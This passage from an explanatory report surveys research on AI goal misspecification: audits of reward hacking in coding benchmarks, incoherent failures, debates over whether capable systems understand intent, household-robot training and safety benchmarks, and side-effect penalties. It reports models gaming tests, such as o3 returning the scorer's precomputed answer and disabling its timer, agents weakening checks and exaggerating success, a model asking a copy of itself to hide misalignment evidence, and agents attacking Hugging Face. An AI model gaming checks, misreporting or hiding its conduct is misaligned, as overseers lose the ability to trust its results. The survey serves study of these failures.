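In June 2026, the company behind the coding tool Cursor checked whether models were solving problems or looking up the answers. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports an audit of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8, at its highest effort setting, on SWE-bench Pro. This benchmark uses real bugs that programmers have already fixed, so the fixes are often on the public web. An AI auditor judged that the model had retrieved the known fix in 63% of its successes.

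When Cursor cut off access to the web and the projects' histories, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, while the older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point. The audit found that Opus 4.8 had retrieved fixes for about 55% of all the tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points, so it could evidently have repaired most of those bugs without looking up the answers.

On a related benchmark, Opus 4.8 appeared to beat Opus 4.6 by about 15 points, but the lead shrank to 6 points when the access was restricted. OpenAI's models didn't show the same escalation from one version to the next. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, lost 20.7 points on SWE-bench Pro, the most of any model in the study, which makes it harder to dismiss the audit as an attempt to discredit its rivals.

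Rogero collects further figures for models released in 2026. METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to game the tasks in about 80% of its attempts at an early version of a test called MirrorCode. In June, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated on its main set of software tasks, so it didn't consider the results a robust measure of what Sol could do. In one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

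During a test of web research, Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then looked for the encrypted answers online and tried to decode them. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failed ones.

Rogero concludes that more capable models game their objectives in more sophisticated ways, but that the evidence on whether they do it more often is mixed. This seems right. The system that drove a boat in circles could not have broken into Hugging Face as later agents did, and that progression is hard to explain without an increase in ability. It is also the best reason to expect more damage, though most of these studies count tricks and don't measure harm. It is notable that MIRI calls the evidence on frequency mixed, because it has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI.

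### Why the results conflict

Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts in one of METR's tests but gained almost nothing from leaked answers in Cursor's test. A model's rate of gaming depends on the test, so researchers can't compare a single rate with a single measure of capability.

A stronger model can look more dishonest simply because people give it harder tasks. Suppose two models are equally inclined to cheat, and each does so on 2% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If four fifths of the weaker model's tasks are easy, it will cheat 5.6% of the time. If four fifths of the stronger model's tasks are hard, it will cheat 16.4% of the time. On a fixed set of tasks, the stronger model can instead look more honest, because it finds more of them easy and has less need of a shortcut. For the public, though, it makes little difference whether cheating increases because of the model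 or because of the work people give it.

Researchers also count different things as gaming. Zhao and colleagues include ordinary programming mistakes, which stronger models make less often, and this helps explain why they found less gaming in those models. Jain counts looking up a published fix, which a programmer might properly do at work. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compares three ways of detecting gaming in programming tasks: hidden tests, a check for edited test files, and a language model acting as judge. The judge was highly effective in clear cases, but definitions matter most in unclear ones.

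Faults in the benchmarks make it even harder to tell cheating from legitimate problem-solving. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that around 30% of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro are broken. If a faulty test rejects a correct repair, a model that looks up the official fix may have found the only answer that would pass.

Small changes in wording can affect cheating rates more than differences between models do. On the short problems in ImpossibleBench, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose instruction. When Zhong and colleagues told it to stop and report any flawed test, it cheated 1% of the time. With the same change, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. On the larger software tasks, stricter wording only lowered GPT-5's rate from 66% to 54%, but an option to hand the problem to a human cut it to 9%. That option reduced Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.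 A comparison between two developers' models may therefore depend on which prompt the researchers chose.

A model may also realise that it is being tested, as Claude Fable 5.2 did when running its shop, and stronger models are likely to be better at this. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues rarely saw a model mention the possibility, but they point out that a model might notice without writing it down. This awareness can encourage a model to game the test. In Cursor's study, one agent tried to reproduce a bug from 2019, failed because the software on its machine was newer than the fix, and concluded that someone had already solved the problem. It then looked for the solution.

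None of these studies isolates the effect of understanding people better, since models that understand more can usually also do more. But better understanding is not enough to prevent gaming. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR reports that models that cheated on its tasks showed they knew their users wouldn't want this, and disavowed cheating when asked.

Uuk and colleagues are more cautious about the whole field. They rated the evidence for reward hacking "weakly plausible", the same grade they gave self-preservation. Only two of the studies they reviewed dealt with reward hacking, and both used artificial conditions. Their review stopped at mid-2025, so the grade doesn't reflect most of the studies described here. But their main complaint, about artificial conditions, applies to many of these too. A test that makes honest success impossible, or leaves the answers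 where the model can find them, doesn't show how often a model would cheat in ordinary use.

A little evidence comes from ordinary use. Rogero cites an August 2026 study in which the research organisation Transluce examined records of people working with coding agents. The agents commonly exaggerated their success and weakened the checks on their work, and nearly 2% of the records contained severe cases.

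Almost all these figures concern systems faking a measure of success, such as making a test pass although the program doesn't work. They provide little evidence about whether stronger systems more often achieve a goal at other people's expense. The traffic experiment is still the most direct evidence on that question, and it used small networks that had no information about people.

### A wrong goal or a hot mess?

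The housekeeper fails consistently. The same robot would evict the family from every house it was placed in. Real AI systems often fail haphazardly instead, and would get the task right if run again. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026) examines which kind of failure becomes more common as models become more capable.

They split a model's errors into two parts. Bias is the part that stays the same each time the model tries a task, and variance is the part that changes. If ten copies of the housekeeper all put the family out, the error is entirely bias. If one evicts the family, another floods the kitchen and the other eight clean the house, the error is mostly variance. The researchers call the share that comes from variance incoherence:

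incoherence = variance ÷ (bias² + variance)

Incoherence is the proportion of a model's error that comes from variance, so a model can improve and still become more incoherent. If bias² is 0.30 and variance is 0.10, incoherence is 25%. If both are 0.05 in a better model, its incoherence is 50%, even though total error has fallen from 0.40 to 0.10.

Hägele and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and several Qwen3 models at least 30 times on each question. The tasks included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. Even on the same question, attempts with longer reasoning were more incoherent than shorter ones, though about as accurate, so the difficulty of long tasks doesn't fully explain the pattern.

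Size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions and somewhat less coherent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they seemed to learn what to aim for sooner than how to move steadily towards it.

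Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. If so, a capable but muddled housekeeper might lock the family out one day and forget to lock the door the next. But we can't rely on failures staying this inconsistent, because developers have a strong incentive to make their agents more reliable, and the researchers confirmed that averaging several attempts reduces variance. (Averaging isn't possible when the first attempt does irreversible harm.) Long tasks also don't always end in confusion, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face kept up a coordinated effort for days.

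The experiments also largely leave out the housekeeper's problem, a badly specified goal. Hägele and colleagues further divide bias into the model's departure from its training goal and that goal's departure from what the designers intended. They believe their tasks contained little of the second kind, since multiple-choice questions have known right answers. They worry that when designers specify a goal badly, this kind of bias would come to make up most of the error, because greater capability shrinks the other parts.

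## Would a capable robot not understand what was meant?

Many people object to the story because a robot that can work out where dirt comes from should also be able to work out that a family wants to live in its own house. A robot clever enough to stop Ham from climbing back in through the kitchen window is probably clever enough to understand what Ham meant, and to know that Ham didn't want to be kept out.

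### The nanny with a dopamine drip

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, made this case at length. His main target was a story in which people tell a superintelligent machine to make humanity happy, and it puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked to pleasure. Nobody can outwit this machine, yet it believes that kindness may require doing something violent to people against their will. Loosemore remarks that most of us would question the sanity of a person who proposed the same plan. He quotes an earlier version of the objection from Bill Hibbard, who complained in 2006 about an imaginary AI that could control the galaxy but couldn't tell a tiny smiley face from a human face.

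According to Loosemore, such stories assume a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which a machine can never doubt the reasoning behind its conclusions. But an intelligent machine would know that its reasoning can go wrong, because its concepts are vague at the edges, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short when time runs out. Its programmers could therefore tell it that the drip plan is one of these mistakes, caused by their own design error. The story works only if the machine replies that it doesn't care. Loosemore thinks a machine would notice this contradiction in its design and rebuild itself to take more account of context.

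Loosemore also suggests a safeguard, code that compares the machine's plans with what its programmers say they intended. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI, whom Loosemore quotes, liked the idea but warned that a machine told to satisfy its programmers might do so by rewiring their brains. Loosemore asks why a machine that has to check first would rewire anyone before checking. In a longer version of the essay, he adds that Yudkowsky's machine skips the check only because it ranks efficiency above everything else, and that a designer could easily give efficiency a much lower priority.

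### What the robot does with what it knows

The usual reply is that a machine can know exactly what people want and still choose by some other standard. In the table of five plans, the robot saw the cleanliness figures but not the value to the family. Suppose it can now see both, so it knows that proper cleaning is worth 70 to the family and evicting them for good is worth −500. If it still ranks the plans by cleanliness, it picks the eviction, which scores 99, whereas it would pick proper cleaning if it ranked them by value.

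Understanding the family may even help the first robot evict them. If it knows how much Ham will mind, it can wait to lock the door until the family is at the seaside, rather than lock it while Ham is taking out the rubbish and has a key in his pocket.

Suppose Ham tells the robot, through the letterbox, that it has made a mistake. The robot can reconsider its reasoning with the humility Loosemore wants. It confirms that an empty house is cleaner and agrees that Ham meant something else by the order, but neither conclusion changes how it scores its plans. In the forum discussion *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a commenter replied to Loosemore that a machine might readily doubt its logical beliefs but have no way to conclude that its goal is mistaken. Loosemore's prediction that the machine would redesign itself has the same weakness, because, as Everitt and colleagues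 proved, an agent that judges the future by its present goal has no reason to replace that goal.

Ham could instead order the robot to do what he means. This would work if the robot's choices depended on its best estimate of what Ham means, but a designer has to build it that way before the robot exists to help. The designer may settle for a proxy, such as getting Ham to say yes. The robot might then check first, as Loosemore wanted, by asking Ham whether he would like the house to stay clean, and count his answer as consent to the eviction.

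This reply refutes Loosemore's claim that the stories are incoherent, but it doesn't show that a real robot would ignore what it knows. Loosemore is right that designers can try to build machines that check with people and act on the answer, though how well this works is an empirical question about real systems.

### The house of cards

Language models have made the objection stronger in one respect, because they encode a great deal about what people want. Around 2015, the roboticist Anca Dragan worried that a robot sent to clean up a room might not know to leave a house of cards standing. One of her students worked on getting a robot to infer this from the room itself, since a house of cards is unlikely to be there unless somebody cares about it.

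In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk she gave after joining Google DeepMind to work on AI safety, Dragan (2024) explains how her view had changed. She says that Gemini, Google's language model, would now know from a description of the room that the person probably cares about the house of cards. She now worries that a model may know people would disapprove, "but that's not the optimization target we give it."

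People instruct a language model in ordinary words, but developers shape its behaviour by training it on rewards. A housekeeper running on one would therefore have two stated goals, the one in Ham's order and the one its training rewarded. It could understand the order perfectly and still do what had earned rewards during training.

Dragan gives the example of a user who asks for a table at a restaurant that is fully booked. The model hacks the booking system and puts the user's name on someone else's reservation. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up, which teaches the model to do it again. As with the eviction, the result is real, but someone else is harmed.

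Dragan finds it promising to ask the model what people want and use its answer as the goal, but in 2024 the answers still depended too much on how the question was worded. She asked a model whether it would make people merely believe they were happy if improving their lives were very costly. It answered no when it had to explain its answer and yes when it didn't.

She also argues that a model that understands people can be harder to correct. If a model sincerely believes people want what it is doing, it has no reason to hide its actions, and they will have plenty of chances to stop it. For example, a housekeeper that had misunderstood Ham might announce the eviction openly. But if the model knows people would object, it can pursue its goal on a large scale only by deceiving them or preventing them from interfering. Dragan thinks the serious risk comes from models that can pursue a goal coherently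 in situations unlike those they trained on.

### How o3 judged its own cheating

METR's June 2025 report on reward hacking provides the clearest early evidence that a model may not act on what it knows. OpenAI's o3 cheated in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks. It cheated more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, which implies a rate of at least 30%. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually cheated in every run. METR suggests that the rate may have been higher on RE-Bench because o3 could read the entire scoring program, though the tasks may also have been harder.

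In one case, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip. The scoring program worked out the correct answer, then timed o3's program and compared its answer with the correct one. o3's program found the answer the scorer had already computed and returned that instead of doing the calculation. It also disabled a function the scorer needed to time it accurately, so the program appeared to finish almost instantly.

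After o3 produced one plan of this kind, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched what the user intended, and it answered no every time. The system that steered the boat in circles had no general knowledge of what its designers intended, but o3 could recognise that the user didn't want this. On some other tasks, however, o3 consistently said that its cheating was what the user wanted.

METR also tested four additions to the prompt for a task that asked o3 to speed up a program for training a language model. It ran each prompt 20 times and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. Three of the additions told o3 to solve the task the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack. These made almost no difference, and o3 still planned to cheat in most runs. The fourth presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, and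 o3 planned to cheat in 14 of the 20 runs.

With samples this small, a result of 14 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 48% to 86%, so a warning could have reduced the cheating somewhat without METR detecting it. Still, none of these instructions came close to eliminating the cheating on that task.

The ten answers are also weaker evidence than they seem. They show that o3 could recognise an unwanted plan when asked about it, but not that it considered the user's wishes while making the plan. METR adds that a model may treat a test as a game in which finding an unusual solution is part of the challenge, and that o3 may have realised that the story about scientists was invented. But people who took the same tests for money almost never cheated in these ways. METR knew of only one case, although people had simpler ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late.

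METR gives an explanation similar to Dragan's. Its tests probably look more like the exercises that train models to get high scores than the conversations that train them to do what users want.

### Newer models and explicit rules

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) tested whether seven newer models would take a shortcut they didn't need. In one task, the model had to predict a number for each row of a table. Each row came from a source, such as a device, and part of the number was a fixed amount specific to that source. The same sources appeared in the training data and the public test, so a model could do very well by averaging each source's earlier results. The hidden test used new sources, so the shortcut was useless there, and only the relationship between the number and the other measurements still held.

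In half the runs, the prompt included a rule against such shortcuts, which mentioned this kind of overlap among others. The table shows how often the models took one across all three of the benchmark's tasks:

| Model | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.9% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.9% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.8% | 62.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.1% | 58.3% |
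| GPT-5.4 | 62.2% | 37.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 51.1% | 59.4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 20.5% | 21.1% |

On average, the rule reduced the rate by about 6 percentage points, mostly because of GPT-5.4. For four of the models, the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Kimi's low rate is partly misleading because the model recorded no experiments in more than half of its runs. Asking models to judge the validity of each experiment as they logged it made no difference.

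Six of the seven models showed awareness of the shortcut in most of the runs where they took it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so every time. But Prasad and colleagues counted a model as aware if it named the shortcut or questioned it, and a model can name a shortcut without knowing that it is unwelcome. Sonnet explicitly questioned whether the method was valid in 34.7% of these runs, compared with only 1.1% for DeepSeek, which usually described the shortcut as a successful strategy. The task was to get the lowest error on the public test, so seeing the shortcut as a success was fairly natural when the prompt didn't include the rule, but it is much harder to defend when the prompt did.

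*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), also gives mixed evidence on whether models understand what was meant. It describes hacking exercises in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters while staying within set limits. Every model tested broke those limits some of the time. When AISI asked afterwards, the models called what they had done wrong less than half the time and often described it as allowed. AISI thinks some of them may have misunderstood the rules. But some models considered in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating, and then took it anyway.

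Attempts to hide misconduct are stronger evidence that a model knows people would object. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) mentions that OpenAI reported observing incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. This fits Dragan's point that a model has a reason to hide its actions only if it knows people don't want them.

Yet Zhong and colleagues almost eliminated GPT-5's cheating on short programming problems by telling it to stop and report any flawed test. Removing the words "pass all tests" had not been enough, since GPT-5 and o3 both still cheated more than 85% of the time. The successful prompt specified what to do when two demands conflicted, whereas METR's additions to o3's prompt were mostly prohibitions. GPT-5 may therefore have cheated partly because its earlier instructions didn't make clear which demand came first.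 But the successful prompt worked less well on o3, so unclear instructions can't explain all the cheating.

### When the request has no single meaning

Ham certainly didn't want to be evicted, but some requests have no definite meaning to discover. Suppose he asks the robot to clear the dining table before guests arrive, forgetting the half-finished jigsaw on it. His daughter has been working on it for three weeks, and his partner would like it gone. The robot may predict everyone's reaction correctly and want to please them all, but it can't find out what Ham meant about the jigsaw, because he never thought about it. It can ask him, or slide the jigsaw onto a board and put it somewhere safe.

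Ambiguity seems to increase gaming in programming tasks too. Gabor and colleagues found that models gamed ambiguous problems far more often than clear ones. But they had only nine ambiguous problems, compared with 145 clear ones, so a few unusual problems could have greatly affected the result. Gaming is also harder to define when the request is unclear. On one of METR's tasks, models often tried to read a set of answers that didn't exist. METR counted this as reward hacking, but conceded that it might not be cheating.

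Bruce Schneier, who writes about computer security, and Barath Raghavan, a computer scientist, argue in *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) that requests always leave something out. They repeat an old joke in which someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator and is told yes, but can't find it because it is in the cells of the eggplant. People usually avoid such misunderstandings by making a reasonable guess from the context or by asking.

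Schneier and Raghavan propose a "genie coefficient" to measure how far an AI system departs from what a reasonable person would have taken a request to mean. The name is a pun on the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality. They distinguish two kinds of bad genie. A "Dionysus" genie, named after the god who granted Midas's wish, takes the request too literally and delivers something the user never intended. It might buy a coffee plantation when asked for coffee. A "golem" genie delivers the right thing but harms whatever is in the way. It might hack the airline when asked to book a flight. Case's robot is a golem, since Ham did want a clean house.

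To measure the coefficient, they would put an agent in a walled-off copy of a real system and give it tempting shortcuts that a reasonable person would reject. They would also give it the same request in several contexts that call for different actions. Its score would reflect its worst behaviour and how much harm each failure would cause. The test would also have to check that the agent did its job. Otherwise, a housekeeper could get a perfect score by refusing to clean, or by asking Ham about every crumb.

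This proposal has no formula or results yet. The reasonable-person standard should work well for an eviction or a hacked airline, where almost everyone would agree. Reasonable people might disagree about the jigsaw, though, and a test could perhaps check only whether the robot asked first or chose something easy to undo. The coefficient would also measure what a system did but not why. A robot that misunderstood Ham and one that understood him but evicted him anyway could get the same score, although better common sense would help only the first.

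In *Measuring the Tendency of AI Agents to Go Rogue*, Schneier and Raghavan (2026) attribute the attack on Hugging Face to a model taking its goal of a high score literally. They expect AI systems to get better at avoiding such behaviour, just as these systems have become better at resisting prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in something the model reads. That comparison may be too optimistic, because developers may unknowingly reward a model for taking a shortcut, which they don't do when it obeys a planted instruction.

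## Would anyone build a household robot with such a goal?

A company has to build and test a household robot before selling it, and its engineers would probably notice long before the first sale if the robot put people out of the house. If the company did sell robots that evicted their owners, it would soon lose its customers.

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, developed this doubt into an argument in a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. According to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, he supports expanding the field of AI safety but thinks its classic arguments have had too little scrutiny.

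### The robot that never reaches the shops

Garfinkel imagines trying to develop a robot that cleans a house as well as a human cleaner does. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. A common way to train such a robot is reinforcement learning with a score that designers write by hand. The obvious score for a cleaner is how little dust remains.
2. A robot trained this way would do terrible things, because people care about much more than dust. It might throw out valuables that happen to be dusty, or rip open a sofa cushion to get at the dust inside.
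3. No other simple score would cover everything that matters in a house, and the alternatives weren't ready. Designers had too little data to train the robot by imitation, and methods that learn a score from people's judgements probably weren't good enough.
4. Nobody would want to deploy a robot that wrecks homes to get rid of dust.
5. So capable house-cleaning robots will arrive only after designers have found a way to convey what people want.

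Garfinkel finds it more natural to expect no capable cleaning robot until designers can give it the right goal than to expect a future full of powerful, destructive dust-minimisers, as someone who stopped at the second step might. Designers also have a strong commercial reason to work on the problem, because a good cleaning robot would sell well.

Garfinkel doubts the assumption that giving an AI system abilities and giving it goals are separate jobs, which he calls the process orthogonality thesis. He accepts the orthogonality thesis that writers on AI risk often cite, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. If the two jobs were separate, engineers could build a superbly capable robot first and add its goal at the end, and one careless line in that goal could be disastrous.

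In some machines, the goal can be set separately from the abilities. Garfinkel suggests that a minus sign in the right place might have made Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, try to lose, although it would probably have been worse at losing than it was at winning. But when a system learns by trial and error, the same training usually shapes both what it can do and what it seems to be trying to do, so a robot that spends its training tearing up cushions gets better at it.

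In the table of five plans, the robots become more capable while their goal stays the same, which is the assumption Garfinkel attacks. A real manufacturer would have received complaints about the third robot, which threw away schoolbags, and would probably have changed the goal before building the fourth.

*A long reply to Ben Garfinkel on Scrutinizing Classic AI Risk Arguments* objects that some of the arguments Garfinkel criticises don't appear in *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom's 2014 book and one of the classic texts in this dispute. That may be so, but the cleaning robot example doesn't depend on who held the assumption.

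Garfinkel also does not entirely rule out the eviction. His slides, *Potential Existential Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, list house cleaning alongside policing and military strategy as activities with highly "nuanced" goals. He writes that failures may emerge when people choose to deploy systems whose goals are too simple for what users want and for the range of things the systems can do. The dispute is therefore about whether people would make that choice.

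### Could a bad goal survive testing?

Garfinkel's argument works best for faults that show up early. Torn cushions would appear on the first day of testing. An eviction couldn't happen until the robot was able to lock a door and work out where dirt comes from, and by then the manufacturer might have sold several earlier models with the same goal. The first two robots in the table would have given their owners no reason to complain about it. (The traffic networks that Pan and colleagues trained also behaved well until they reached a certain size.)

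A rare fault can also escape testing even if the robot's abilities never change. Suppose a bad goal causes trouble in one house in a thousand, perhaps because so few houses have a door the robot can lock from inside. A trial in 30 homes has a 97% chance of missing the fault. If the company then sells 100,000 robots, about 100 households will have the problem.

Garfinkel's general answer to such worries is that gradual progress would make it much easier for people to notice faults and fix them. This is reasonable for schoolbags, which the owner can retrieve from the bin, but less reassuring when the first failure does serious harm.

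A product doesn't have to be very good before people buy it. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) put the combined market for cleaning and lawn-mowing robots at $10 billion, despite the machines' narrow abilities. They estimate that a robot that could fold laundry and clean with more than 90% reliability would open up a large consumer market even at about $20,000. At 90% reliability, a robot that did ten jobs a day would fail at about one a day, though most of those failures would presumably be minor, such as towels left unfolded.

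Customers also have less reason to reject a robot that harms somebody else. The robot that evicts its owners is an unusually bad product because it harms the people who bought it. A robot that kept the house spotless by dumping rubbish over the neighbour's fence might get good reviews. The models in the vending-machine tests likewise cheated suppliers and customers while the owner's bank balance grew.

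The best evidence against Garfinkel's fourth step comes from software. Developers sell coding agents that sometimes weaken the checks on their own work, and people buy them because they are still useful. Schneier and Raghavan imagine similar problems with general assistants. An assistant asked to schedule a meeting might snoop for a password to get into the calendar, and one asked to save money on a phone plan might cancel the plan.

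These assistants also weaken Garfinkel's objection to process orthogonality. Developers first give a language model broad abilities by training it on enormous amounts of text, and a user can then direct those abilities with one sentence, so in this respect the goal does come last. But the same training also gives the model a great deal of information about what people want, so a model told to keep the house clean already has the information that people live in houses. It may still not act on that information, as o3's cheating showed.

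### How the home robots of 2026 learn to clean

Household robots now on sale or in trials don't choose their actions by a cleanliness score. Rivière and Denain found that every leading company working on the hardest household tasks starts from a foundation model, a large, broadly trained network that engineers adapt to particular jobs. Many of these are vision-language-action models, which take in camera images and a spoken or written request and output movements.

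Such a model learns largely by imitation. People carry out a task, often by guiding a robot through it, and engineers record what they do. Suppose a person in one recording moves the gripper 10 cm to the left to reach a sock, and the network would have moved it 7 cm. Training adjusts the network to shrink the 3 cm error, then does the same for other movements. Training never measures dirt. If the person leaves a crumb under the table, the robot matches the recording best by leaving the crumb there too. It might learn to lock a door if somebody demonstrated that, but nothing in this training would lead it to discover that locking the family out saves work.

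Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, trained its π0.5 model on about 400 hours of recordings from the mobile robots it used in its experiments. It also used recordings from other robots and web material such as captioned images. The model followed instructions 94% of the time in conditions unlike those in its training. The rate fell to 80% without the web material, and to 33% without recordings from stationary robots in many other homes.

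Figure, which makes humanoid robots, uses a similar approach. *Project Go-Big* describes a robot that learned to find its way around using only videos of people. *Introducing Helix 02* describes a system in which one network turns input from cameras and touch sensors into commands for every joint. Figure trained the layer beneath that network, which handles balance, entirely in simulation.

A language model can also act as a planner. If someone asks it to clear the table, it might have the robot pick up a cup, put it in the sink and come back for the plates. According to Rivière and Denain, Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models for this kind of work. Such a planner proposes steps that look like a sensible response to the request. Case's robot instead compares every plan it can generate by how clean the house would end up.

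Developers could again give robots a score to maximize, though. They train the language models partly by reward, and a manufacturer might one day train the whole robot on customers' ratings of how clean their rooms look.

Some robots still rely on a person for both the goal and the skill. 1X's humanoid NEO is already on sale for about $20,000, but an operator in a virtual-reality headset controls it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). The operator presumably knows, without being told, not to remove the family from the house.

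Garfinkel was right to doubt that companies would sell robots whose goal is to minimise dust, but much of the progress has come from training robots to imitate people, for which he thought there was too little data. Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that Figure's robots completed 56% of their trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. The jobs were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, and a trial counted as completed only if the robot finished the whole job. A model trained without Figure's recordings of human behaviour completed 9%.

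The difficulty of stating the goal also probably doesn't explain why good cleaning robots have taken so long. In Ohio State News' *Why household robot servants are so hard to build*, the roboticist Ayonga Hereid mentions irregular objects, poor touch sensing, clutter, stairs, and people and pets walking about, but not the goal. Rivière and Denain think the main bottleneck is transfer, a robot's ability to cope with objects and homes it hasn't seen before. A robot that can't reliably pick up a sock would clean poorly even with a perfect statement of what its owner wants.

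### Do home robots carry out requests safely?

Garfinkel's slides distinguish incompetence, such as a self-driving car veering off the road, from misalignment, in which a system competently pursues a goal that differs from its users' goals. The eviction is a case of misalignment, but many accidents with household robots would result from incompetence. *HomeSafe-Bench* (2026) warns that a small error in what a robot sees or how it moves can injure someone or cause severe damage.

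Robots can also do harm by obeying orders they should refuse, and most of the tests concern this. *SafeAgentBench* (2024) set 750 tasks in a simulated home and tested nine agent designs, each with four language models. According to a review, *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), 450 of the tasks were hazardous, and agents refused only 5–10% of the hazardous instructions. On the detailed hazardous tasks, the highest risk rate was 69%. The review also covers AGENTSAFE, a set of 1,350 hazardous tasks on which even some models with good perception refused almost nothing.

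In both tests the instruction itself reveals the harm. *IS-Bench* (2025) comes closer to ordinary housework, with 161 scenarios that contain 388 safety risks, and each task can be completed safely. It checks some safety conditions just before an action and others only at the end. In an example from *EMBGuard* (2026), the agent moves a blender to the countertop, soaks a sponge and wipes the sink. For this task, a check of the first kind might require the agent to unplug the blender before any water comes near it. The review reports that agents showed little awareness of such risks, and that prompting them to reason about safety made them safer but less likely to complete the task.

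Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark builds its questions from hospital injury reports, but it grades written answers, and a robot may not do what it would recommend in writing. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests both judgement and action, using 91 hazardous and 12 safe simulated scenes. In 34 of the hazardous scenes, the instruction sounds harmless and only the image shows the danger. For example, the robot may be told to close a microwave while a cat is sitting in the path of the door. None of the hazardous tasks can be completed safely, so the robot should decline them.

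Twelve agents based on vision-language models controlled a robot arm by choosing simple actions, such as picking something up at a chosen point in the image. When the researchers asked only whether an instruction was risky, ten of the twelve identified more than 87% of the hazardous ones as risky. When the agents controlled the arm, only two refused in more than 70% of episodes. The researchers had to tell the agents that everything in the images was real, because otherwise the agents often called the baby a doll before acting on it.

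The failures had different causes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra described closing the microwave near the cat as risky. When it controlled the arm, it planned to keep clear of the cat but hit it anyway, so it used poor judgement in going ahead and also carried out its plan poorly. In about half of the harmful episodes, the agents never mentioned the victim or the hazard in their short explanations. They may not have noticed, but they wrote the explanations after acting and could have left things out. Scenes involving poisoning, such as putting medicine within a child's reach, ended in harm in 61.1% of episodes.

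Chang and colleagues also tested eight vision-language-action models. These almost never refused, and caused little harm only because they could rarely do the tasks. After the researchers trained three of them further on demonstrations that contained no hazards, those three completed more of the safe tasks but also caused more harm. The training had made them better at doing what people told them, including things they shouldn't have done, without giving them a worse goal.

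To test for the housekeeper's failure, researchers would need to give a robot an innocent, open-ended job that it could do either safely or by a more thorough method that harms somebody, and see which it chose. A robot that closes a door on a cat because someone told it to close the door doesn't show this failure, because it has taken no shortcut. *IS-Bench* has innocent jobs, but its risks come mainly from missing precautions. Chang and colleagues could not have tested the housekeeper's job because their simulator can't show dirt on a surface.

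## What would stop the housekeeper?

Case's robot evicts the family because that plan has the highest cleanliness score. A designer could try to prevent this by taking points off for damage, stopping the robot from always choosing the highest-scoring plan, leaving it unsure whether its score is right, or changing how it is trained. Researchers have worked on all four approaches, mostly with proofs and small simulations.

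### Charging the robot for damage

Under the theorem, an incomplete goal drives everything it omits to the minimum. But Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot keeps those omitted things exactly as they were, a rise in its score is a real gain for people. In the example with cleanliness and freedom, a family that starts with both at 1 would keep its freedom and end up with a value of 3.85. A designer can't simply list the omitted things for the robot to protect, though, because they are numerous and mostly unknown.

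Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, looked for a penalty that works without a list. At each step, their agent receives:

task reward − β · (deviation from a baseline state)

The number β sets the weight of the penalty. A flat ban on irreversible changes would be too strict, because some jobs require them. If a vase stands in the robot's way as it crosses a room, going round it takes only a moment, so even a small penalty saves the vase. If the robot has to make an omelette, the same penalty won't stop it from breaking the eggs, because it would lose the whole reward for the omelette if it didn't break them.

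One way to measure the deviation is relative reachability, the average loss in the robot's ability to reach other states. Suppose the house has 1,000 possible states, and the vase is intact in 500 of them. Once the robot has smashed the vase, it can't reach any of those 500, so the loss is 0.5. In the simplest version, moving the vase to a shelf causes no loss, because the robot can put it back.

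*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses goals in place of states. Its method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent some extra goals that it doesn't pursue. Before each action, the agent compares how well it could achieve each of these goals after acting with how well it could after doing nothing. The penalty is the total change divided by what the agent could achieve by doing nothing, multiplied by a weight λ.

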